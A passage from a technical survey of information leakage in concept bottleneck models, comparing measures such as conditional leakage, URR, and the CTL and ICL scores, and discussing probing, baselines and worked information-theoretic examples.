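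Makonnen and colleagues gave each concept a leaked term by taking a second random weighted sum, this time of the remaining *d* − *b* features. They constructed the concept's score without a trained encoder, by adding the leaked term and fresh noise to the original sum and converting the total to a probability. A small neural network with random weights then turned the true concepts and the leaked terms into probabilities for five labels, from which they drew the label at random.

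Raising *b* leaves fewer features for the leaked terms, so the estimated leakage should fall. Makonnen and colleagues tried 30 values of *b* in each setting and averaged five runs at each value. Each setting had 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, and low or moderate noise. They used 70% of the examples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

They compared XGBoost, random forest and multilayer perceptron (MLP) classifiers, mostly with default settings. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees grown separately. The MLP was a plain neural network with one hidden layer.

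The estimate fell as *b* rose in nearly all settings, but the classifiers differed considerably. XGBoost's estimates declined most clearly and were rarely negative, although they fluctuated when there were many concepts and more noise. The MLP's estimates were reasonably good at low noise but erratic, and occasionally negative, at higher noise. The random forest's estimates were often negative. They were also small and hardly varied with the amount of planted leakage, especially with few examples or more noise. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to the random forest's poor probability estimates and its tendency to overfit. It may also happen because a random forest usually considers only a random subset of inputs at each split, so it cannot always ignore useless ones.

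Makonnen and colleagues say that all the negative values occurred in the "smallest dataset setting (d=500)", which is ambiguous because *d* is their symbol for the number of features, but 500 was also the smallest number of examples. A shortage of examples would be the more natural explanation. With 500 examples and 200 concepts, the combined classifier has 400 inputs and only 350 training examples. The test set has 75 examples, so a single example whose correct label receives a probability of 0.01 adds 0.09 bits to the average loss.

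Makonnen and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise and the small number of runs, and regard them as a sign of implementation problems rather than evidence against the measure. This is a fair defense of the measure's definition, but averaging more runs would remove only random error. If the combined classifier consistently overfits more than the concepts-only one, the average stays too low. Overestimates are harder to notice, because an estimate that is 0.3 bits too high looks like ordinary leakage.

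Makonnen and colleagues tested the direction of the trend but did not compare the estimates with the true number of leaked bits, so a classifier that underestimated every value by half would have passed. They also kept *b* below *d* − *k*, so more than *k* features always contributed to the leak, and they never checked whether the estimate is zero when nothing leaks. A complete concept set would provide that check, since its conditional leakage is zero for any model.

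Estimates were also generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a narrower bottleneck creates more potential for leakage, but this doesn't fit the planted data very well, because a formula produced the scores and no model had to fit information into them. The difference could equally come from the classifiers, since the combined classifier has 100 inputs with 50 concepts and 400 with 200.

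XGBoost's advantage may partly reflect how the scores were constructed. If the features have unit variance, the sum used to compute each score has a standard deviation of about √*d*, or 22 for 500 features. About nine in ten scores then lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, and much of the leaked information is in tiny differences near 0 and 1. Decision trees depend only on the order of the values, so they can split between 0.9990 and 0.9999 as easily as between 0.3 and 0.7, but such small differences are much harder for an MLP to use. The ranking of the classifiers could change on a real model with more moderate scores, or with logits.

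The error formula suggests choosing the classifier with the lowest held-out loss for each entropy instead, because each log loss is an upper bound on its entropy and the lowest gives the tightest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues recommend optimising the two classifiers separately for this reason. Choosing the pair with the highest leakage estimate would be a mistake, because a poor concepts-only classifier also raises the estimate. Makonnen and colleagues propose investigating a single classifier for both predictions, which might ensure that adding the scores never increases the loss. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods estimate information without training a classifier, but they also have errors.

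Makonnen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on trained models. They generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 features, the first 160 of which determined the concepts, and jointly trained soft CBMs on them. They expected leakage to fall as they increased λ, the weight of the concept loss, because passing label information through the scores is more advantageous when λ is low. The estimates did fall for each number of concepts they tried, and were lower overall than those for the planted scores. However, the true leakage of these models is unknown, so the result again supports only the direction of the trend. They did not test real datasets.

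To compare leakage between datasets, they suggest dividing the estimate by I(*Y*;*X*|*C*), the most that any representation could leak about the label. This requires a third classifier, which predicts the label from the input and the concepts. The ratio would range from 0 to 1 if the estimates were exact. It is undefined for a complete concept set, where both quantities are zero, and unstable for a nearly complete one.

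### The same subtraction for nuisance factors

One can replace the label in this procedure with any other annotated property. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a nuisance factor *N*, such as the colour of the floor in a 3dshapes image when floor colour is not one of the model's concepts. They train one MLP to predict *N* from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the representations. They then divide the difference in log loss by the factor's entropy:

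URR = [H(*N*|*C*) − H(*N*|*Ĉ*,*C*)] / H(*N*).

This uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is the share of the uncertainty about *N* that the representations remove once the concepts are known. If the floor has four equally likely colours, unrelated to the concepts, H(*N*) is 2 bits. Representations that narrow the colour down to two equally likely options remove 1 bit, so the URR is 50%. When there are several nuisance factors, Almudévar and colleagues average the ratios across factors.

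They designed their tasks so that the concepts alone do not determine the label. On 3dshapes, the label is the object's shape and the concepts are its colour and size. They kept only images in which these concepts, together with the floor and wall colours, determine the shape, so encoding the two background colours helps the model predict it. The task on MPI3D, another image set with known properties, is similar, but the nuisance factor that helps to predict the object's shape is its horizontal position.

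The other three datasets use attributes as both concepts and nuisance factors. CUB's 112 attributes are divided into 27 groups, such as wing colour. Each run uses 12 randomly chosen groups as concepts and the other 15 as nuisance factors. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 20 attributes as concepts and 65 as nuisance factors. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories. The language model GPT-3 generated its 143 attributes, and the image-and-text model CLIP labelled which ones each photograph has. Of the 143 attributes, 64 are concepts.

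The table gives the average URR, as a percentage, for nuisance factors related to the label. The ordinary network was not trained on concepts. The minimal CBM is Almudévar and colleagues' own model, which penalises input excess by pulling each representation towards a fixed target for its concept's value, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The figures are for the strongest penalty they tried.

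| URR (%) | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Energy-based CBM | 25.2 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Minimal CBM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

On 3dshapes, concept training removed more than half of the background information that the ordinary network encoded, and the penalty removed the rest. The minimal CBM's accuracy in predicting the shape fell to 30.1%, compared with 100% for the ordinary CBM, although both predicted every concept correctly. This drop supports the URR figures, because a model that doesn't encode the background colours lacks information it needs to identify the shape.

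URR and accuracy do not agree for autoregressive CBMs, which round their concept predictions to 0 or 1 before passing them to the label predictor. Their URR on 3dshapes was 18.4%, about the same as for an ordinary CBM, but their accuracy was only 29.7%. Almudévar and colleagues measured URR on the representations before rounding, so it reflected background information that the label predictor never received.

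They also measured URR for properties unrelated to the label. A CEM's representations removed 40.9% of the uncertainty about orientation in 3dshapes, almost as much as the ordinary network's 42.7% and twice the ordinary CBM's figure. For vertical position in MPI3D, the CEM's representations removed 15.5%, the ordinary network's 11.3% and the CBM's 7.4%. The minimal CBM had a URR of 0.0% in both cases, even with the weakest penalty.

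The penalty had much less effect on CIFAR-10, where URR only fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal may depend on the capacity of the network. Concept errors are another likely cause. The models predict only about 85% of CIFAR-10 concepts correctly, and their mistakes depend on what is in the photograph. If a model tends to miss "has wheels" when a vehicle is partly hidden, then a wrong score for a car contains information about the photograph that the true concept does not. The models make no such mistakes on 3dshapes or MPI3D, where concept accuracy is 100%.

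### Why URR values are hard to compare across datasets

The numerator of URR is I(*N*;*Ĉ*|*C*), and representations cannot remove more uncertainty than the concepts have left. Since H(*N*|*Ĉ*,*C*) is at least zero,

URR ≤ H(*N*|*C*) / H(*N*).

The right-hand side depends only on the dataset and the choice of concepts. If the concepts contain no information about the nuisance factor, the limit is 100%. Suppose instead that the factor is an attribute that half of all birds have, and that one can always guess it from the concepts with 95% confidence. Its entropy is 1 bit, but only 0.29 bits remain once the concepts are known, so even a representation that encoded the entire photograph could not have a URR above 29%. With 99% confidence, the limit would be 8%.

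URR probably has a low limit on CUB. Every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so if the 12 groups of concepts identify the species, they also determine all the remaining attributes. H(*N*|*C*) would then be zero, and so would the true URR of any model. Twelve groups may not distinguish all 200 species, but they should leave few candidate species. The CBM's 3.8% could therefore be most of what was available to leak, while 18.1% on 3dshapes might be a small share. These two figures therefore don't show that CBMs leak less on CUB. Almudévar and colleagues do not report H(*N*|*C*), which would resolve this.

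Comparisons within a dataset avoid this problem if every model has the same concepts and nuisance factors. On CUB, however, the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The ordinary network has 3.8% and the minimal CBM 2.4%, each with a reported spread of ±1.0 points. URR also has the estimation error derived above, here (*K*₁ − *K*₂)/H(*N*), so an estimate can be negative or exceed the limit. When the true value can only be a few percent, a slightly worse fit by the concepts-only MLP could account for much of the result.

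Dividing by H(*N*|*C*) instead of H(*N*) would make the limit 100% for every dataset where the concepts leave some uncertainty about *N*. It would also magnify the estimation error when little uncertainty remains. If H(*N*|*C*) is 0.02 bits, a difference of 0.01 bits between the two misfits changes the ratio by 50 percentage points.

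## The concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

Conditional leakage and URR treat all of a model's representations as one block, so they do not show which concept leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2026) defines two scores that start from single concepts and pairs of concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is a normalised version of label excess. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts have in common than the true concepts do.

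### From bits to a score between 0 and 1

For a single concept,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − I(*c*ᵢ;*Y*)] / H(*Y*)).

The numerator is the label excess defined earlier. Dividing it by the label's entropy turns it into a share of the total uncertainty about the label. Taking the maximum with zero clips negative values to 0. A model's CTL is the average of these scores over its concepts.

For a pair of concepts,

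ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*ĉ*ⱼ) / √(H(*ĉ*ᵢ)H(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − I(*c*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ) / √(H(*c*ᵢ)H(*c*ⱼ))).

If the scores take finitely many values, both terms lie between 0 and 1, and a term equals 1 when each variable determines the other. The formula subtracts the term for the true concepts because related concepts, such as black wings and a black tail, share information even in a model with no leakage. A model's ICL is the average over all pairs.

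In Case A, the label is 1 if at least one of two independent concepts is present. The first score encodes both concepts, and the second score equals the second concept. The first concept's label excess is 0.5 bits and the label's entropy is 0.811 bits, so its CTL is 0.5/0.811 = 0.62. The second concept's CTL is 0, which makes the model's CTL 0.31. For ICL, the first score has four equally likely values and so 2 bits of entropy, while the second has 1 bit. The first score determines the second, so they share 1 bit of information, and the true concepts share no information. The pair's ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0 = 0.71.

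Both numbers come from a single leak. The only extra information in the first score is about the second concept, which also raises CTL because the second concept helps predict the label. A high CTL therefore does not imply that the scores contain label information missing from the concept set, which is complete here. ICL is symmetric, so the value of 0.71 does not show which of the two scores is impure.

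The normalisation affects comparisons between models. Suppose the first score in Case A also encoded two unrelated random bits. Its entropy would rise from 2 to 4 bits, and ICL would fall to 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.5, although the score would still reveal the second concept completely. Random bits like these do not lower CTL, but CTL depends on the number of label values. With 200 equally common bird species, H(*Y*) is 7.6 bits, so a score with one extra bit about the species has a CTL of 0.13. If the label had two equally common values, one extra bit would give a CTL of 1.

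### Clipping and averaging

Clipping stops one concept's negative excess from cancelling another's positive excess. If one score has a normalised label excess of 0.3 and another has −0.3, their plain average is 0, while their clipped average is 0.15.

Gains and losses within a single concept still cancel, because clipping comes after the subtraction. In Case B, the label was the pair (*c*, *r*) and the encoder output *r* instead of the concept *c*, so the label excess was zero. Suppose the encoder now outputs *r* on a random half of the images and 0.5 on the rest. The score then carries 0.5 bits about the label, all of it leaked, while the true concept carries 1 bit. The label excess is −0.5 bits, or −0.25 after dividing by H(*Y*) = 2, and clipping turns this into 0. A concept that the model predicts badly and that also leaks can therefore get the same CTL as a pure one, whereas the unclipped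 value would at least have indicated a problem. A low CTL is thus much more informative when concept accuracy is high, because an accurate score loses little of the concept's information about the label.

Clipping also biases the scores upward. Because of estimation error, a leak-free concept may score slightly above or below zero. Clipping sets the negative scores to zero and keeps the positive ones. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average after clipping is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Averaging over more concepts does not reduce this bias. With a standard deviation of 0.02 per concept, a pure model would have a CTL of about 0.008.

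That is about as large as the effect of a severe leak in a single concept on a big model's score. If one of CUB's 112 scores fully identified the species and the other 111 were pure, the leaking concept's CTL would be at least 0.87, because its true value carries at most 1 of the 7.6 bits. The model's CTL, which averages over all the concepts, could still be as low as 0.008. Averaging dilutes a leak even more in ICL, since 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs. The values for single concepts and pairs are therefore worth reporting alongside the averages.

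In Case C, the two scores determine the label only together. Both CTL values and the ICL are 0, so the leak goes undetected even without averaging.

### Ranking two models

Parisini and colleagues also give a rule for deciding which of two models leaks more. If one score is higher for model A than for model B and the other is comparable, A leaks more. If one score is higher and the other lower, the comparison is inconclusive.

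*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies this rule to models that diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. CTL did not differ materially between the models, and ICL was lower for the context-aware one, so by the rule it leaked less. The comparison is easier in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which trains a group of CBMs on AwA2 with a penalty that pushes their concept predictions apart. The penalty risked making the models differ by encoding extra information, but their mean CTL was 0.157, against 0.184 for the baseline, and their mean ICL was also lower.

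The verdict can depend on what "comparable" means. Suppose each score in the task from Case A now encodes both its own concept and the label. Either score then determines the label, so CTL is 0.62 for both concepts, and the model's CTL is twice the original model's 0.31. Each score has three possible values, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The two scores still share 1 bit, so ICL is 1/1.5 = 0.67, slightly below the original 0.71. The comparison shows that the new model leaks more only if 0.67 and 0.71 count as comparable; otherwise it gives no verdict. With real models, a sensible way to decide is to retrain the same model from different random starts and check how much CTL and ICL vary.

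### What makes a CBM leak

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to identify four causes of leakage in ordinary CBMs: weak concept supervision, overly expressive scores, missing concepts, and a label predictor that is too simple for the task.

Concept supervision is the weight λ of the concept loss in joint training, and a low λ gives the label loss more influence over the scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among the concepts of a single design. In CBMs trained jointly on news articles with pictures, the concepts with the largest prediction errors had significantly higher CTL than the rest.

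Raising λ reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, but not to zero. One likely reason is that soft scores can leak even when the label has not influenced them, as Mahinpei and colleagues found. In Moreau and colleagues' tests, encoders trained only to detect concepts still had a CTL of about 0.03 on the news task. Clipping introduces positive error, which could account for part of such nonzero scores, and it is impossible to separate this error from actual leakage using the scores alone.

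CBMs that pass logits to the label predictor leaked more than those that pass probabilities. The difference in CTL must come from training or from estimation errors, because converting a probability to a logit is reversible and doesn't change its mutual information with the label. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost identical as inputs to a label predictor, while the corresponding logits, 6.9 and 9.2, are far apart. A label predictor that receives logits can therefore use differences between very confident scores, so joint training can reduce the label loss by encoding information in those differences.

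Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 classes of model that Parisini and colleagues compared. TabularToy, whose label is 1 if at least two of three independent concepts are present, illustrates why one would expect this. Suppose the third concept is missing from the annotations and both remaining scores encode it in addition to their own concepts. Each score then provides 0.5 bits of information about the label, while its true concept provides 0.19, so CTL is 0.31. The two scores each have 2 bits of entropy and share 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5. ICL is high even though neither score contains information about the other's concept, because it compares the two scores with each other and both encode the third concept.

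The incentive to leak in this situation can be large. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, whose label predictor learned only from true concepts, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM with 500 extra unlabelled activations, trained to predict the label well when its concepts are corrected, reached 73.3%. Concept AUC was nearly the same, at 93.9% for the independent model and 93.7% for the hybrid.

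The fourth cause, a label predictor too simple for the task, applies even when no concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with such a predictor in 7 of 9 comparisons. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present (XOR). A linear label predictor cannot compute this from the two true concepts, but it can succeed if the encoder adds the label to one of the scores. If the first score encodes both its own concept and the label, its CTL is 1, because the true concept alone provides no information about the label. Its ICL with a pure second score is 0.71, because the first concept and the label together determine the second concept. The remedy is a more flexible label predictor, though that makes the final step harder for a person to follow.

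The missing-concept and simple-predictor results count how many comparisons went in the expected direction, so they are good evidence that these factors matter but weak evidence of how much. The exceptions, one in 15 and two in nine, could be noise, or the models involved could leak in a way that CTL and ICL do not detect.

### Vectors instead of numbers

Information in a CEM's vectors is harder to estimate than information in a single number, so Parisini and colleagues changed the scores for CEMs by no longer subtracting the corresponding value for the true concepts.

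Without that reference, a score of zero no longer indicates a pure representation. In Case A, the second score exactly matches its own concept and has a CTL of 0, but leaving out the subtraction gives 0.311/0.811 = 0.38. The changed scores can still show whether a CEM's vectors contain more or less information as the training settings change. They cannot be compared with the CTL and ICL of an ordinary CBM, because part of the difference would come from the formula.

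A CEM's vectors carry label information by design, but Parisini and colleagues also found interconcept leakage and what they call alignment leakage in them. They measure alignment leakage with a separate score.

The result on interconcept leakage is more surprising because, contrary to the pattern in ordinary CBMs, the vectors carried more information about other concepts as concept supervision increased. Part of this increase may not be leakage. When two true concepts are correlated, a vector that represents its own concept more accurately also predicts the other one better, which raises a score that lacks the true-concept reference. That doesn't explain an increase for independent concepts. A plausible alternative is that a stronger concept loss makes the network's shared features encode every concept more clearly, and each vector picks up more of this information because it has many dimensions.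 Ordinary CBMs would be less prone to this because they represent each concept with a single number, which can hold much less additional information.

How much this counts against CEMs depends on whether one regards leakage as a defect in itself. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and defines the term by splitting each representation *ĉ*ᵢ into a part *c̄*ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual *R*ᵢ that it leaves alone. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

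- Sufficiency: I(*Y*;*R*|*C*) ≈ I(*Y*;*X*|*C*). The residuals together contain all the label information in the input that the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(*Y*;*c̄*ᵢ|*R*ᵢ,*Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*;*c*ᵢ|*C*₋ᵢ), where the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. Given everything else in the bottleneck, the part that an intervention changes is as informative about the label as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

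CTL does not distinguish benign leakage from other kinds. In the TabularToy example with a missing concept, each score encoded its own concept and the absent third one, which gave a CTL of 0.31. In an ordinary CBM, correcting the first concept overwrites its score and erases the information that score held about the third. A CEM can keep that information, because a correction only selects between two vectors that both depend on the image. If the vectors encode the same two bits as the scores, they hold the same information about the label, but only the ordinary CBM loses some of it when a person corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that, on the bird task with 22 concepts, CEMs gained at least as much from corrections as an independently trained CBM, but only if random concepts had been corrected during the CEMs' training.

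The defence works less well for interconcept leakage. Leaked information about a concept that is already annotated fills no gap in the annotations, and a large amount of it would violate the localisation condition. In Case A, the first score already reveals the second concept, so the second score adds no information about the label once the first is known. The true second concept would add 0.5 bits given the first concept. The left side of the condition is therefore 0 and the right side is 0.5. If a CEM's vectors reveal one another's concepts to that extent, its leakage is not benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, however the label predictor uses it. Mild interconcept leakage is compatible with the condition, which requires only approximate equality.

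### Training against a leakage score

Moreau and colleagues use CTL both to evaluate models and to train them. Their CBM combines the image and the text of a news article to predict concepts such as "athletic performance", and from these it predicts whether the article is about sports, music, food or technology. They compute CTL as above but normalise ICL differently, dividing the whole difference by the entropies of the predicted concepts:

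ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*ĉ*ⱼ) − I(*c*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ)] / √(H(*ĉ*ᵢ)H(*ĉ*ⱼ))).

For Case A this again gives 0.71, because the true concepts share no information. The two versions can disagree when the true concepts are correlated, so their values are not interchangeable. Suppose two concepts with 1 bit of entropy each share 0.5 bits, and each score encodes its own concept and one further attribute. The two attributes are independent of the concepts but share 0.5 bits with each other. The scores then share 1 bit and have 2 bits of entropy each. In Parisini and colleagues' version, ICL is 1/2 − 0.5/1 = 0, so the leak goes undetected. In the version with a single divisor, it is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Before clipping, this second version is negative only when the scores share less information than the true concepts do, which makes it easier to interpret.

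For training, Moreau and colleagues add a penalty to the usual losses. It is the squared and unclipped form of CTL,

([I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − I(*c*ᵢ;*Y*)] / H(*Y*))²,

with a smooth estimate of mutual information, so that training can follow its slope. The square penalises a score for carrying too little label information as well as too much. Clipping would give no signal at all below zero. But the penalty is smallest when the amounts of information match, and the information itself may be different. In the variant of Case B where the encoder outputs *r* on half of the images, the penalty is (−0.25)² = 0.0625. The encoder could remove it by predicting the concept correctly, or by outputting *r* on every image, which would be a worse leak. Only the concept loss favours the correct prediction.

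On the news task, the penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed clearly between articles on food, music and technology, where the concept should hardly matter. By the end, they were almost the same. ICL also fell substantially, although the penalty does not include it. Moreau and colleagues had also found a strong correlation between CTL and ICL, and concluded that reducing task leakage can be enough to reduce interconcept leakage. Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are defined, since in Case A one leaked concept raised both.

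They also replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each concept and label and sums the curves. This lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. These figures appear to be averages over models with and without the penalty, because both comparisons have the same overall mean accuracy and almost the same mean CTL. Moreau and colleagues report a CTL of 0.005 elsewhere for the new label predictor combined with the penalty. If that also holds for this experiment, the CTL without the penalty would be about 0.27 for the linear predictor and 0.29 for the new one. The more flexible predictor would then have lowered CTL only in combination with the penalty, which would weaken the experiment's support for the finding that simple label predictors cause leakage.

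This work has a weaker reference for "true" concepts than the experiments on binary annotations. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts for the news task, and the annotated values are similarity scores that other networks computed between each concept's name and the article's text and image. These scores can contain information about the category that has little to do with the concept. CTL subtracts all the category information in the scores, so it measures only what the model adds.

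With the smaller of two base networks, the full method had the lowest CTL on all four datasets, as one would expect of a model trained to minimise it. The exception was with the larger network on 15 of CUB's species, where the independently trained CBM had a CTL of 0.025 and an ICL of 0.006, compared with 0.045 and 0.010 for the full method. The CBM was also much less accurate, identifying 72.3% of the birds compared with the full method's 85.3%.

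## Probing concept outputs for information they should not carry

CTL and ICL depend on estimates of mutual information. A more direct way to look for leakage is to pick something that a concept score should not reveal and try to predict it from the score.

### Predicting one concept from another's score

Mahinpei and colleagues ran this test in 2021. If two concepts are independent, a pure score for one predicts the other no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. They jointly trained three CBMs on 2,000 examples from a toy dataset with three independent concepts. One model had all three concepts, and the other two lacked the third. One of those two also had a spare, unlabelled score that could have represented the missing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later adapted the dataset into TabularToy.

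In the model with all three concepts, each score predicted its own concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. When the third concept was missing, the two remaining scores predicted it with AUCs of about 0.75 and each other's concepts with AUCs of about 0.65. Adding the spare score helped only a little. The two labelled scores still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of just under 0.7 and each other's concepts with AUCs of about 0.6.

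The spare score predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, so Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it did not consistently represent that concept. However, an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. If the ±0.4 is a standard deviation, most runs must have had AUCs far from the chance level of 0.5. Training did not fix whether a high spare score should mean "present" or "absent", so the score may often have represented the concept well, with the sign reversed in some runs.

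These AUCs came from the raw scores, without a trained probe, so they could reveal a leak only if the other concept tended to push the score up or down. In Case A, the first score is 0.04 or 0.99 when the second concept is present and 0.01 or 0.96 when it is absent. The "present" score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the raw AUC is 0.75. If the encoder instead gave 0.96 when both concepts are present and 0.99 when only the first is, the raw AUC would fall to 0.5, although a trained probe could still recover the second concept perfectly.

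Mahinpei and colleagues trained a probe for concept whitening, a method that decorrelates a network's features and rotates them so that chosen features line up with concepts. They used images of handwritten digits from one to six, with the concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three". The probe, a small convolutional network, could predict any of the three concepts from any single feature with over 95% accuracy. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so a probe that always predicts "absent" would be right about 83% of the time. The features therefore do leak information about other concepts, but less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

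The evidence for sequentially trained models and hard concepts comes from predicting the label instead of another concept. In the parity test described earlier, a sequential model reached 69% accuracy from two concepts that were always absent. Lockhart and colleagues repeated this test with a classifier that gives each image the majority label of the three training images with the most similar scores. This avoids the risk that a neural network fails to converge. Accuracy was 67.3% from soft scores and 50.5% from rounded ones. Despite such results, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol".

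In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each recording which side of a random plane through pixel space an image lies on. With 100 such concepts, a label predictor distinguished odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy from soft scores and 78.3% from hard values. They took the second figure as a sign that hard concepts can leak too. But the true value of a random concept also gives the image's side of the plane, so most or all of the 78.3% comes from information in the concepts themselves, and only the 14-point gap is clearly leakage.

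Results on CUB are better evidence that rounding is not enough to remove leakage. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on the annotations of individual photographs, then fitted a linear probe to its scores. The probe identified 57.2% of the birds from the soft scores and 52.1% from the rounded ones, compared with the 37.5% reported earlier for a classifier trained on the true annotations. Some of this gap may be harmless, because a model that learns from thousands of photographs can average out individual annotators' mistakes.

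### What a probe result shows

If a probe predicts a property well on new examples, the representation contains information about that property in a form the probe can extract. If it predicts badly, a different probe, or the same one trained on more data, might still succeed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Choose a class of probes *V*, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average log loss that any probe in the class can approach when it predicts *Y* from *X*, and H_V(*Y*) the lowest without *X*. The usable information is

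I_V(*X*→*Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*).

The class *V* must include probes that ignore their input. Usable information is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent, and it equals ordinary mutual information when *V* contains every possible function.

In Case A, the amount of usable information depends heavily on the class of probes. Suppose each probe can cut the first score at only one point and output one probability on each side. The best cut for predicting the second concept lies between 0.01 and 0.04. Below it, the concept is always absent. Above it, the concept is present in two of three equally likely cases, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average loss is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. A probe with three cuts could extract the full bit.

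Processing can add usable information even though it can never add mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. In a milder case, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM on three mutually exclusive concepts, which by themselves predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The label predictor reached 95.9% from unbounded scores but 89.5% when the encoder squashed its scores into the range from 0 to 1. Squashing is reversible, so the squashed scores may have carried just as much information in a less accessible form.

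In principle, enlarging the class of probes never reduces the information they can extract, provided both the original and enlarged classes can output the label's overall frequencies. With limited data, however, a larger probe may overfit.

A weak probe result is only a lower bound on the information a representation carries. On CUB's individual annotations, Saralajew and colleagues found that a linear probe identified 52.2% of the birds from a CEM's concept probabilities and 68.6% from its vectors, close to the model's own 67.5%. They treat the success on the vectors as evidence that the probe was strong enough, and conclude that the probabilities lack information the vectors contain. But the CEM's label predictor reads the vectors, so training favors making label information accessible there. It does so less for the probabilities, where a non-linear probe might find more.

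### Choosing a baseline

A high probe accuracy also needs a baseline, and chance is often the wrong one. Leakage research most often uses the accuracy of the same prediction made from the true concepts. Lockhart and colleagues also ran the parity test with no digits removed. The two true concepts reveal the parity of two digits out of ten and leave the other eight to chance, so they already give about 60% accuracy. Soft scores gave 64.2%, which is 14 points above chance but only about 4 above this baseline. Rounded scores gave 59.6%, close to the baseline.

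Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used this baseline on knee x-rays. They trained CBMs with a single concept and compared each with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. Across ten concepts, the oracle's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model's concept scores must therefore have carried a lot of information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

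The sequential model's error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other, with standard deviations below 0.01. The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.09 grades, and Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential model as similar to the oracle. But the differences fit the finding that sequential models leak too.

Several measures described earlier use the same reference, including the classifier comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Makonnen and colleagues' estimate of conditional leakage, and the ordinary forms of CTL and ICL. The oracle impurity score from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues uses true concepts to extend the cross-concept test to correlated concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compares whole models, using an independently trained CBM as the minimal-leakage reference.

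A true-concept baseline does not measure how much a probe has learned by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this problem for language models by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

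| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words.

A similar control for CUB would give each species a random yes-or-no label. A probe could predict these labels on new photographs only by recognising the species from the concept scores. If it predicted the random labels about as well as real concepts, the apparent impurity might just reflect species identity.

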